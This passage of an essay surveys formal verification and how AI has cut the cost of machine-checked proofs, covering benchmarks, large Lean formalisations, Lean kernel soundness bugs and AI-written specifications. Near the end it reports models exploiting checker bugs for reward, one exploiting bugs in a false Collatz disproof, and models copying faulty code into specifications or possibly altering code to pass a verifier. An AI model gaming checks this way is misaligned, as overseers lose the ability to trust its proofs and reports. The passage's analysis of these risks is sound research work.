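Hooker answers this with the "Anna Karenina principle", which says that an undertaking fails if any one of many requirements is missing. This is plausible, but it makes her theory hard to test, because one can blame another missing requirement for any failure that hardware does not explain. She admits that it is difficult to establish whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

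Graphics chips are also the best counterexample to the rule that specialised hardware loses. They won because purchases by millions of gamers were already funding improvements. A large market that funds better hardware therefore matters more than whether the chips are general-purpose. That market can shift. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers, the networks behind most chatbots, could lead developers to neglect alternatives that might be better in the long run. Benefiting from the hardware trend seems nearly necessary for a tool meant for wide use, and a small project that competes with the trend needs its own market very quickly.

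### Sutton and the value of better search

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws a related conclusion from 70 years of AI research. It argues that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

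SAT solvers seem to fit this pattern, since they search without knowing whether a formula describes a chip or an access policy. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested how much of their progress came from faster computers. They ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on a computer from 1999 and on another from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. These are the best results for each combination:

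| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Older solvers | 73 solved | 93 solved |
| Newer solvers | 106 solved | 195 solved |

The newer computer alone added 20 solved problems and the newer solvers alone added 33, but together they added 122, because newer solvers could make better use of the newer hardware. Grasp, a solver from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and only 76 on the new one, despite twenty years of hardware progress. The same change of computer took a solver from 2019 from 77 problems to 195.

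The test probably makes the newer solvers look somewhat better than they are, because developers had long used the same problems to tune their programs. Even so, it supports Sutton's emphasis on methods that scale, though it also shows that people still have to invent those methods. It also fits the account by Fisher and colleagues, who list faster processors and better automation as separate reasons for the recent progress of formal methods.

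The proofs about CompCert and seL4 so far count against Sutton's lesson, because experts wrote them by hand and built in a great deal of human knowledge. Intel's engineers also relied on their understanding of multipliers. Sutton could reply that building in knowledge always helps in the short term, and that better proof search will eventually overtake it. But his lesson is about how to find answers, so it doesn't cover specifying which answers people want. More computation might help draft a specification, but people would still have to decide whether it was right.

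These hand-written proofs also show that a single important system can be verified without a tractable search. Wide use does seem to require one, because people could hardly settle Amazon's billion queries a day by hand.

### What the specialists blame

When Garavel and colleagues asked their 130 experts in 2020 what was holding back formal methods in industry, the answers were mostly about people and tools. The experts could choose up to 12 factors from a list, including these:

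| Limiting factor | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack proper training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools are limited and not professionally maintained | 66.9% |
| Methods do not fit into industrial design processes | 66.9% |
| The methods are hard to learn | 63.8% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
| Too costly, with no perceived immediate value | 26.9% |
| Other approaches to quality work better | 13.1% |

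The experts may have put too much blame on a shortage of people with their own training. Verification tools spread among Amazon's customers and Facebook's programmers, who had no training in logic. The low figure for cost is also doubtful, since lack of training and poor tools both make verification expensive. In the interviews by Brugger and colleagues, ten of the 29 interviewees raised costs and benefits when discussing barriers, and one called verification "ridiculously expensive". That sample was also biased, because 17 of the original 30 participants helped to develop tools that they used.

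Still, the survey suggests an eighth condition, that ordinary users did not have to do the difficult part themselves. It fits the nine cases better than most of the original seven. At Amazon and Facebook, the software did the difficult part, and at Intel, a few specialists did it while hundreds of other engineers designed the chip. Anyone can compile a program with CompCert without reading its proof. By contrast, the early advocates of program proving expected programmers to produce proofs, the British mandate required them to, and ICOT expected them to manage parallelism. If this condition is right, training every engineer is less urgent than the survey implies.

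When asked for the most urgent research priorities, 70% of the experts chose more efficient verification algorithms and 68.5% chose more usable tools. Only 31.5% chose more expressive and user-friendly languages, the lowest share for any named option. Garavel and colleagues caution that a badly designed language can make analysis much more demanding. SQL shows how much a good language can achieve, but it succeeded together with software that found efficient ways to answer its queries. The Fifth Generation project failed even though it had an elegant language.

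### Few cases, hindsight and a movable verdict

Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of seven conditions. Even if every answer were a plain yes or no, there would be $2^7 = 128$ possible combinations, of which nine cases can cover at most nine. Intel, Amazon and Facebook have a "yes" in every column, so they don't show which conditions mattered. The conditions also overlap. For example, a tractable search makes early results more likely, and a paying customer usually insists on a clear goal.

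Larger collections of cases can leave out failures. Huang and colleagues identified 65 potentially relevant systems and reviewed more than 30, all of which had to be both verified and in use. Their review is a good guide to how successful teams worked, but it can't show whether failed teams worked differently. Sources also disagree on basic facts such as how much work a project took. Huang and colleagues give six person-years for CompCert and 31.2 for seL4, about twice the figures that Fisher and colleagues give.

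Successful tools can also stop being counted as formal methods. One expert told Garavel and colleagues that a formal tool is usually renamed once it succeeds. Others said that type checking, which catches errors such as adding a number to a name, is an idea from formal methods that programmers now take for granted. Leaving out such cases makes the field look less successful than it was.

Hindsight may be the most serious problem, because several of the conditions were hard to judge at the time. Gaines's *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, written in the project's early years, argued that chipmakers would soon produce more chips than professional customers could absorb. Only consumers could buy the rest, so computers had to become easy enough for anyone to use, which the Fifth Generation project would achieve. On this view, the project was following the trend in computing. Gaines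 was right that consumers would buy enormous numbers of chips, but they bought them in ordinary personal computers.

CompCert shows the opposite error. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, expresses surprise that Leroy spent years on the compiler when so little precedent suggested it could succeed. Someone applying the seven conditions at the start would have found no paying customer, no early results and no automatic way to find the proof, and might well have refused to fund it. Specialists can also misjudge the future of their own field. About a third of the experts polled in 2020 did not really expect a major breakthrough in formal methods, yet six years later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

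The results depend as much on how success is defined as on which cases are chosen. The Fifth Generation project has a "no" in the last column because few people outside it used its machines, but it would get a "yes" if judged by its legacy. Bibel reports that Western scientists rarely took their Japanese colleagues seriously before the project and treated them as equals afterwards. Warren rated ICOT's research as equal to that of three leading institutes in America and Europe, which were themselves created largely because of ICOT. Shapiro noted in 1982 that the project was also meant to raise Japan's prestige through original research, and ten years later he considered that goal fully achieved.

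Changing this one entry would undo much of the pattern in the table. A bet would have succeeded without a paying customer, ordinary hardware, help from the trend or a tractable search. The project's vague, grand ambitions would also look like an advantage, because they alarmed other governments into funding similar research. These three witnesses all sympathised with the project. Legacy is still a reasonable standard for basic research, but a poor one for a safeguard that has to work by a certain date.

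## How far AI has cut the cost of proof

Experts wrote the proofs of CompCert and seL4 by hand. The trading firm Jane Street estimates that seL4 took about half a person-day of proof work for each line of C. AI models can now do much of this work. When a theorem's statement is already settled, they may have cut the labour of proving it by a factor of thousands. In one 2026 software project, where people also had to decide what to prove, they cut the labour by a factor of about four or five.

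### A model in a loop with a checker

Suppose an AI model has to prove in Lean that the drug pump's `cap` function never returns more than the limit. The work might go like this:

1. The model splits the proof into two cases, depending on whether the request is over the limit. It gets the first case right, but in the second it asserts that the request equals the limit.
2. Lean accepts the first case and rejects the second. The error message shows what is still missing, a proof that the request is at most the limit, given that it is not greater than the limit.
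3. The model reads the message and tries again, this time calling a built-in procedure for whole-number arithmetic.
4. The kernel accepts the finished proof.

Language models often state falsehoods with confidence, but Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this does little harm in proof writing because a bad guess wastes only computing time.

The checker also lets a model complete a long proof piece by piece. Suppose a proof needs twenty lemmas and the model has an even chance of getting each one right. It would need about a million attempts on average to get all twenty right at once ($2^{20} \approx 1{,}050{,}000$). If the checker reports on each lemma separately, the model can keep the correct ones and retry the rest, which takes about forty attempts at individual lemmas.

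Developers use checkers to train models as well. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes $k$ proofs of the same theorem. Each proof gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not, and the training program compares that reward with the average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j.$$

It then adjusts the model to make attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Nobody has to write a reference proof or grade the attempts.

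If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all eight about 92% of the time. Developers therefore need either a large supply of problems that the model can only just solve, or enough computing power to make many more attempts at hard ones.

The other weakness is that training rewards whatever the checker accepts. A model that stumbled on a kernel bug like the one found in July 2026 would receive full reward for a false proof and become more likely to exploit the bug again. Training therefore needs the same safeguards that people use for proofs from strangers, such as listing the axioms and running a second checker.

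### What the vericoding benchmark measured

Vericoding means having an AI model write code together with a machine-checked proof that the code meets a formal specification. The name is a play on "vibe coding", in which people describe a program in ordinary language and accept whatever the model writes. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested models on 12,504 specifications, about half of them new problems:

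| Language | Tasks | Success rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Rust, with the Verus verifier | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Here is a task of this kind in Dafny, a language designed for verification. The first three lines are the specification, and the model has to write the rest.

```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= m
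{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= k <= a.Length
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The lines marked `invariant`, which the model had to write, are most of the proof. The second one states that `m` is at least as large as every number the loop has processed so far. An automatic solver confirms that this is true before the loop starts and that each pass keeps it true. When the loop ends, it has processed the whole list, so the solver can conclude that the specification holds.

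This division of labour probably explains most of Dafny's lead. Verus also uses a solver, but it checks ordinary Rust, whose numbers have a maximum size, so the model often has to prove that no calculation exceeds it. The model also has to follow Rust's rules about which parts of a program may change which data, and it has seen fewer examples of Verus, which is newer. In Lean, the model generally has to spell out steps that Dafny's solver would find on its own, although Lean's built-in procedures can fill in some of them. The languages were also tested on different sets of tasks, so the gap between 82% and 27% isn't due to the languages alone.

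Adding a plain-English description made no significant difference to the results, which makes sense because a complete specification already contains everything the program has to satisfy. Because the benchmark supplies that specification, it leaves out the work of turning a vague request into an exact one. The `Largest` example passes the solver, but a program that returned the largest number plus one would also pass, because the specification doesn't require `m` to be in the list.

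Other benchmarks cover some of the work that vericoding leaves out. In DafnyBench, the model gets a finished program and only has to add the missing hints. The best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. *VeruSAGE*, by Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, uses 849 proof tasks from eight real systems written in Rust, where a proof may depend on definitions scattered over many files. The best combination of model and software agent completed more than 80% of them, and more than 90% of a further set that human experts had not yet finished. CLEVER, described in *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, has 161 problems in Lean and requires the model to write the specification too.

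| Benchmark | What the model gets | What it must write | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Program and specification | Hints for the solver | 96% |
| VeruSAGE-Bench | Program and specification from a real system | Proof | Over 80% |
| Vericoding | Specification | Program and proof | 27–82% |
| CLEVER | Description in English | Specification, program and proof | Few solved |

Scores drop as the model has to supply more of the answer. All of these results come from models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, uses the vericoding tasks alongside Dalek Bench, which tests whether a model can complete and repair proofs inside an existing Lean project. This is closer to a verification engineer's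 daily work.

### Theorems with millions of lines of proof

The most striking evidence that AI has made proof faster comes from mathematics. Claude took 11 days to turn the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, with limited human guidance, according to *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026). People had expected the job to take years.

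Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, tries to put a number on the saving. OpenAI had taken 17 hours to verify in Lean its 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Cook assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort to formalise as a page of an undergraduate textbook, which works out at 800 hours a page. The total by hand would be

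$$166 \times 800 = 132{,}800 \text{ person-hours},$$

or nearly 8,000 times as long. The factor of 20 is a guess, and 17 hours on the clock may hide a great many machines working at once, so this is not a comparison of prices. Even if Cook's estimate for human labour is ten times too high, though, the difference in time is close to 800-fold.

AI has also found new arguments, which is harder than formalising known ones. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the problem that SAT solvers work on. The hypothesis was that the worst-case time to solve a formula with $n$ variables must grow exponentially, as $2^{\delta n}$ for some fixed $\delta$ above zero, even for 3-SAT, where each condition involves at most three variables (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). The new algorithms take $2^{o(n)}$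 steps, which means that the exponent grows more slowly than $n$.

The refutation probably won't make verification tools faster soon, even though they send SAT solvers enormous numbers of queries. If the exponent were, purely for illustration, $n/\log_2 n$, a formula with 1,000 variables would still take about $2^{100}$, or $10^{30}$, steps in the worst case, which is infeasible. Practical solvers already handle much larger formulas because the formulas that engineers produce have structure to exploit. The lasting lesson for verification is about AI's ability to find proofs.

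The episode also shows that someone has to check that the formal statement matches the announced one. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the company announced. At Anthropic, AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one. The hypothesis is false in any case. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow wrote that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

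The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Its 17 million lines fill 175,187 files. According to pengowray's *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, two of these files contain the whole claim and the rest support it. Alpöge steered the work towards a promising combination of ideas before Claude overtook him. In his announcement, he shared his intuition that the argument "will be massively simplified, likely immediately".

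A shorter proof took five days. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) checked both proofs in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A second kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend in the long version, and six kernels accepted the short version in a five-hour run.

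The number of lines is therefore a bad measure of how hard a proof was or how valuable it is. Length still matters for software, because engineers have to recheck a proof whenever the program changes, and that is slow when the proof is two hundred times too long. But short proofs are not necessarily clear. The readable edition that Sernau's team also posted is about four times as long as the compact one.

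People are still working to understand the mathematics. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November, but it still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen numbered claims that it did not prove. The Lean version had no such gaps.

### Why a program is a different kind of target

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and nobody has needed to revise it since. The formal statement was in Mathlib before Alpöge began. The whole claim, including the generalised version, takes twenty-odd lines. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause and shows that loosening one strict inequality would make the statement false. Checking the lines this way is delicate, but a patient reader can do it.

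No one could do the same for a large program in an afternoon. Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that the top-level specification of seL4, a very small kernel, was almost 5,000 lines long. Specifications also change with the product. If a messaging app starts letting users link a second phone, "only the recipient can read the message" needs a new definition of the recipient, and some of the old proofs will no longer apply to the app.

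Mathematicians also had years to agree on the definitions in Mathlib before AI models relied on them. A proof about a program needs definitions of the processor, the operating system and the network, and for most software someone has to write at least some of these first.

In other respects programs are easier. De Millo and colleagues complained in 1979 that proofs about programs are long, shallow and dull, which made them a miserable job for people. Dullness does not stop an AI model, and 17 million lines of number theory are good evidence that length alone no longer does either. Models that can do this can very likely find the proof for a dose cap that is correct and correctly specified, or for most of the routine code in a hospital.

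Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells expertise in both, but they give a good example. Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe one of Anthropic's software packages in Lean, and sometimes in TLA+. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs, including errors in the timing of simultaneous tasks. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but say the exercise doesn't show that the code is now correct, because Claude chose what to describe and what to leave out.

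### Software that AI has helped to verify

The software projects of 2026 vary a good deal in how much they prove. One of the first was a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library. According to de Moura, a general-purpose AI model with no special training in theorem proving translated it from C, got it through the existing tests and then proved this theorem for all data $d$ smaller than a gigabyte and every compression level $\ell$:

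$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d, \ell)) = d.$$

No file can come back damaged, which is the property users care about most. But a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy the equation, so tests are needed to show that this one compresses. OpenNET reports that Claude later proved a more demanding property of the zlib code in the Linux kernel, that it follows RFC 1950, the document that defines the format. A proof about the library covers only the library, however. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified zlib and finding a memory error in the Lean runtime underneath it.

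Anthropic's proofs covering 123 open-source libraries, made with the verification company Theorem, are far larger. They total 180 million lines, about 900 times the length of the original proof of seL4 (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). A typical program in the set had 18,000 machine instructions and 600,000 lines of proof, or roughly 33 lines per instruction.

The property is much weaker than seL4's, however. The proofs rule out crashes and memory errors, but they don't show that a program's answers are right. They start from 239 entry points, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, so an application that calls a library in some other way has no guarantee. Accepting these limits let the researchers get their specifications from the existing fuzz tests with almost no extra work, and nobody had to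 redesign the libraries.

These proofs also concern code compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors with a clean, fairly simple design. Most servers and desktop computers use x86, which is harder to describe exactly. In October 2026, the companies Zellic and V12 announced what they believe is the first published proof of how a complete x86 program, including the standard C library compiled into it, behaves when Linux runs it (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). They combined frontier models with expert human guidance. The proof covers only one program, but its description of the processor should be reusable in proofs about other programs.

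Few projects provide a direct comparison of human effort with and without AI. The best figure comes from slides by Lean (2026) about the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that handle digital money. A borrow checker rejects programs in which two parts could interfere with the same piece of data. Verifying this one took 27 working days with AI, against an estimated five to six months without. At 21 working days a month, that is about four to five times faster. However, the estimate comes from people who did not do the work without AI, and a single project is limited evidence.

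Still, a saving of this size is about what one would expect when only part of a job gets cheaper. If a fraction $f$ of the work is proof and AI makes that part $k$ times cheaper, the whole job becomes cheaper by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}.$$

seL4 took eleven person-years of proof and two of design and programming. If AI had cut the proof work a hundredfold, the total would have dropped from 13 person-years to about 2.1, a sixfold reduction. Eliminating the proof work entirely would have reduced the total only 6.5-fold. Some of those eleven years probably went into working out what to prove, which would make the real limit on the reduction lower. To do much better, AI has to take over design and specification as well, where the checker can't catch mistakes.

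Verification also has to keep up with changing code. Microsoft is rewriting SymCrypt, its core cryptographic library, in Rust. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean, where people can prove things about it. According to the Lean slides, the code is still evolving, and the team verifies it as engineers write it, without restricting them to a special subset of Rust. Earlier projects often avoided this problem by freezing the code or starting from scratch.

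Signal Shot uses the same route for the messaging app Signal. De Moura's plan is to translate Signal's Rust code with Aeneas and have AI help to prove it correct in Lean. Tegmark lists the stages in slides for the Beneficial AI Foundation, which runs the project. The team starts with the protocols, by writing down abstract descriptions of each one, of what an attacker can do and of the security properties wanted. The list includes the following:

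- PQXDH, with which two phones agree on their first secret key in a way meant to withstand quantum computers
- the Double Ratchet, which keeps changing the key so that stealing one does not expose the whole conversation
- SPQR, which extends that protection against quantum computers to the later keys

A proof about a protocol does not cover mistakes in the code that implements it, which is why the translation from Rust matters. For the work between the protocol and the code, the foundation has built AI agents, some of which draft formal statements while others look for proofs, and a "blueprint" that tracks which results depend on which. Kohli and Chaudhuri's proofs with Gemini also concern Signal. The app is a good target because cryptographers have already done much of the work of defining what "secure" means.

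### What people in the field expect

De Moura thinks AI is now capable enough, and that the remaining barrier is the readiness of the platform, meaning the libraries, translators and checkers around it. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) argues that verification will stop being a cost once AI can write verified software as easily as ordinary software. De Moura builds the leading platform, so he has a stake in this view, and the calculation for seL4 suggests that writing specifications will remain a cost for some time. He partly agrees, because he wants AI to move fast but leave people the work of defining what "correct" means before anything gets built, which he calls productive friction.

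RAND, an American research institute, has studied the use of formal methods closest to AI safety with the help of 23 experts. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the question as whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. The results of 2026 make this more plausible for some parts than for others. Encrypted connections, file formats and access rules have fairly clear specifications, and AI has already helped to verify software of this sort. The programs that share out work among thousands of AI chips are harder to verify, because they change constantly and much of what they must do is run fast.

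In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering after decades as "a bit of a fringe pursuit". Jane Street's change of mind is some of the better evidence that he was right. The firm's programmers care a great deal about correctness, yet its spokesman said for 25 years that it was not interested in formal methods outside special cases such as hardware. It is now building a formal methods team in London and New York.

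Lower cost is only one reason for Jane Street's interest in proofs. AI agents produce so much code, with so many odd bugs, that reviewing it has become the bottleneck, and proofs could replace some of that review. Agents also work better when they get precise feedback. Jane Street has already seen this with type systems, which can rule out a whole class of errors rather than the single instance a test rules out, and it hopes proofs will help agents further.

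Most companies are less able to follow Jane Street's example. The firm controls its own version of the programming language OCaml, so it can change the language to make proofs easier, and its programmers complain when promised type-system features arrive late. Jane Street finds that AI models still need human help to get through a complex proof. But a programmer often knows why a system works without knowing how to put the reasons in a form that a proof assistant will accept, and the models can supply that expertise and do most of the tedious work. Users of earlier tools had to learn this difficult skill or leave it to a few specialists.

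## What a checked proof leaves unproved

A company that lets AI write a program and its proof still has to decide whether the theorem is the one it needed. This Dafny program provably meets a specification for sorting a list of whole numbers:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line requires each number in the result to be no larger than any number after it. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so the proof is valid and Dafny accepts the program.

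### The missing clause

The specification should also require the result to contain the numbers that went in. There are several ways to write this, and some are too weak. Suppose the input is [3, 1, 3]:

| Result | In order | Same length as the input | Same numbers, ignoring repeats | Each number as often as in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | Yes | No | No | No |
| [0, 0, 0] | Yes | Yes | No | No |
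| [1, 3] | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| [1, 1, 3] | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| [1, 3, 3] | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the condition in the last column excludes every wrong result. In Dafny it is `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`, where `multiset` counts how often each number occurs. With both clauses, every list has exactly one permitted result. The specification still doesn't limit running time, so a program could try every possible order until it found the right one. At a billion attempts a second, sorting 20 different numbers this way could take 77 years.

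Experts overlook gaps like this too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes an AI-written specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, but didn't require the result to include all the shared elements. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", even though a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

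An assumption can also make a theorem worthless. If a specification requires a sorted result only for lists that are both empty and non-empty, every program meets it, because no such list exists.

### Failures at each level of the trusted base

The specification is part of the trusted base, and real systems have failed because of errors in it. The HACMS aircraft that could leave its permitted zone had that flaw because its specification was wrong, not because of an error in a proof. In EPaxos, a method by which several computers agree on the order of commands, the proof itself was at fault. According to *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021), EPaxos came with a TLA+ specification and a safety proof, but someone found a safety bug several years later. People had written the proof by hand, and no computer had checked it.

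Assumptions about **hardware and surroundings** can fail while every theorem stays true. Meltdown, an attack that researchers disclosed in January 2018, let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory on many Intel processors:

1. The program tries to read a secret byte that it has no permission to read.
2. Before the processor has finished checking permission, it starts on the next instructions. They use the byte, a number from 0 to 255, to choose which of 256 places in memory to load.
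3. The processor refuses the read and discards the results. However, the chosen place remains in its cache, a small and very fast memory.
4. The program times a read from each of the 256 places, and the fastest one reveals the byte.

The seL4 proofs describe what values the instructions produce but not how long the instructions take, so the proofs could not rule out this attack. The seL4 developers had to add a protection to the version for Intel-type processors.

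**Unverified code at the edges** has caused many of the known bugs in verified systems. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs. Most were in the thin layer of unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk, and none were in the protocols that the proofs covered. Similarly, the few errors that testers found in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover.

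The verified Lean version of zlib shows how such a bug works. Kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not know anyone had verified the code, and told it to look for flaws. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tried 105 million inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code. But one 156-byte file claimed to contain $2^{64}-1$ bytes of data, and Lean's runtime, the unverified C++ code underneath every Lean program, adds 24 bytes to such a figure before reserving memory. The largest number it can store is $2^{64}-1$, so the sum wrapped round:

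$$24 + (2^{64}-1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}.$$

The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them, the kind of error attackers exploit. Lean (2026) released a fix on 14 April. Claude also crashed the library's archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about.

### A summer of checker faults

The last level is **the checker**. Between July and September 2026, people using AI found several ways to make Lean accept a false statement. Patrick Hulin found the first with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the notes for 22 July (Lean, 2026). The bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture followed within a week. Daniel Selsam found three more faults with OpenAI's internal models, according to the notes for the September release (Lean, 2026).

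*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in Lean's compiled code that the security company Trail of Bits found while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definition or by running a compiled version, which is faster. For an instruction to cut one byte from an extremely distant position in a piece of text, the definition gave an empty text and the compiled version gave the whole text. Combining the two results “proved” that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, because the user had chosen to trust the compiler.

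| Reported in 2026 | Fault | What would expose the false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A hostile program running alongside the kernel could trick it | Comparator, Lean's tool for untrusted proofs |
| 28 July | The kernel missed a check on one kind of definition | An up-to-date copy of the independent checker nanoda |
| September | Some of the kernel's answers depended on which questions it had already answered | nanoda |
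| September | The kernel skipped a safeguard when it could not settle an expression's type | Neither the kernel nor nanoda. A third checker, lean4lean, probably would |
| September | A 32-bit counter in the runtime overflowed and corrupted memory | A checker that does not use Lean's runtime |
| September | Compiled code disagreed with its definition | The list of axioms, which shows that the proof trusts the compiler |

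Lean (2026) acknowledges that the bug of 28 July got past even comparator, so it is worth running a second checker. Paulson knew of no case in which a second checker had caught a kernel error, but de Moura now reports several. Selsam found more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes turned up in a deliberate search for faults, not in anyone's real work. Nanoda also accepted one of the September proofs, so a second checker reduces the risk of error but doesn't eliminate it.

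Paulson points out that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs. The Lean kernel bugs all require an input built to exploit them, so they pose little threat to an honest mathematician. They matter more when the author is an AI model rewarded for every accepted proof. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, one of two people betting on the question expects models to exploit such bugs, because reinforcement learning "consistently produces models that cheat". The Collatz case gives this only some support, because Kumar could not rule out that the model had read about one of the two bugs it exploited.

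### Specifications written by AI

People can fix a checker once for everyone, but each new program needs its own specification. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, wants AI to help write specifications, and calls the task intent formalization. A request such as "remove duplicates" shows why it is difficult. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user might want [1, 2, 3, 4] and another [1, 3, 4], with both 2s gone, and the request fits either result. Lahiri concludes that only the user can finally say whether a specification is right.

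The proposal covers specifications of increasing strength. The weakest are a few tests for cases where the request is ambiguous. Stronger ones include conditions that a program checks as it runs and full logical specifications for a verifier. The strongest are written in a specialised language from which a tool generates the code. Lahiri's colleagues used AI to translate the prose standards for 20 network formats into one such language, and a verified compiler then produced the programs that read those formats. This removes coding errors, but the generated program will still contain any mistake in the specification.

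Several studies from 2026 measure how often AI gets specifications wrong. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked models to specify the valid inputs and correct answers for 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. They tested each specification on the site's own cases and on "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Newer models have since replaced all three and probably do better.

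A little under half of GPT-5.3-Codex's errors would have been hard to notice in ordinary use. It would have scored 76.6% if the tests had included only valid inputs and correct answers. So on nearly a fifth of the problems, its specification accepted everything it should have, but also accepted an invalid input or a wrong answer.

Completely empty specifications seem to be rare. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 specifications that AI models had written along with proofs that Verus accepted. Only 104 (1.5%) excluded every input or permitted every output. In a more typical failure, a program should have returned the shortest list in a collection, but the specification required only a list of the right length. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it would have allowed the answer [9].

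Concrete tests contradicted 23.6% of the 7,081. Another 29% were flagged only because Verus couldn't prove them equivalent to the benchmark's reference specification, which could mean a real difference or just a proof the solver couldn't find. The share with defects was therefore probably between a quarter and a half. The study included older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4, so today's rate should be lower. It also found that a model whose proofs pass more often doesn't necessarily write better specifications. DeepSeek-Reasoner's work passed the verifier 24 percentage points more often than Llama's, but its specifications didn't clearly match the references any better.

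When a model can see the program, the specification it writes may also describe what the program does instead of what it should do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, had three models write specifications for 903 faulty C programs, each with a plain-language statement of its purpose. Because the programs were faulty, a good specification should make verification fail. Only about a quarter of the programs got a specification that matched the requirement. The models produced 1,730 specifications that were well-formed enough to check, and 185 of these let the faulty program pass. The models had copied the program's mistake into 111 of them, and the other 74 were too weak to catch it.

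These figures are rough because the study turned off the models' reasoning and sorted the specifications by running tests, whose results agreed only moderately with human judgement. But the incentive to copy the code is clear. When the programs were correct, 22.7% of specifications led to a successful proof if the model saw only the code, compared with 18.5% if it also saw the requirement. Training a model to get past the verifier could therefore teach it to describe the code instead of the requirement. The model might even change the code, and *Spec-Harness* (2026) notes that existing methods for Java do not check for that.

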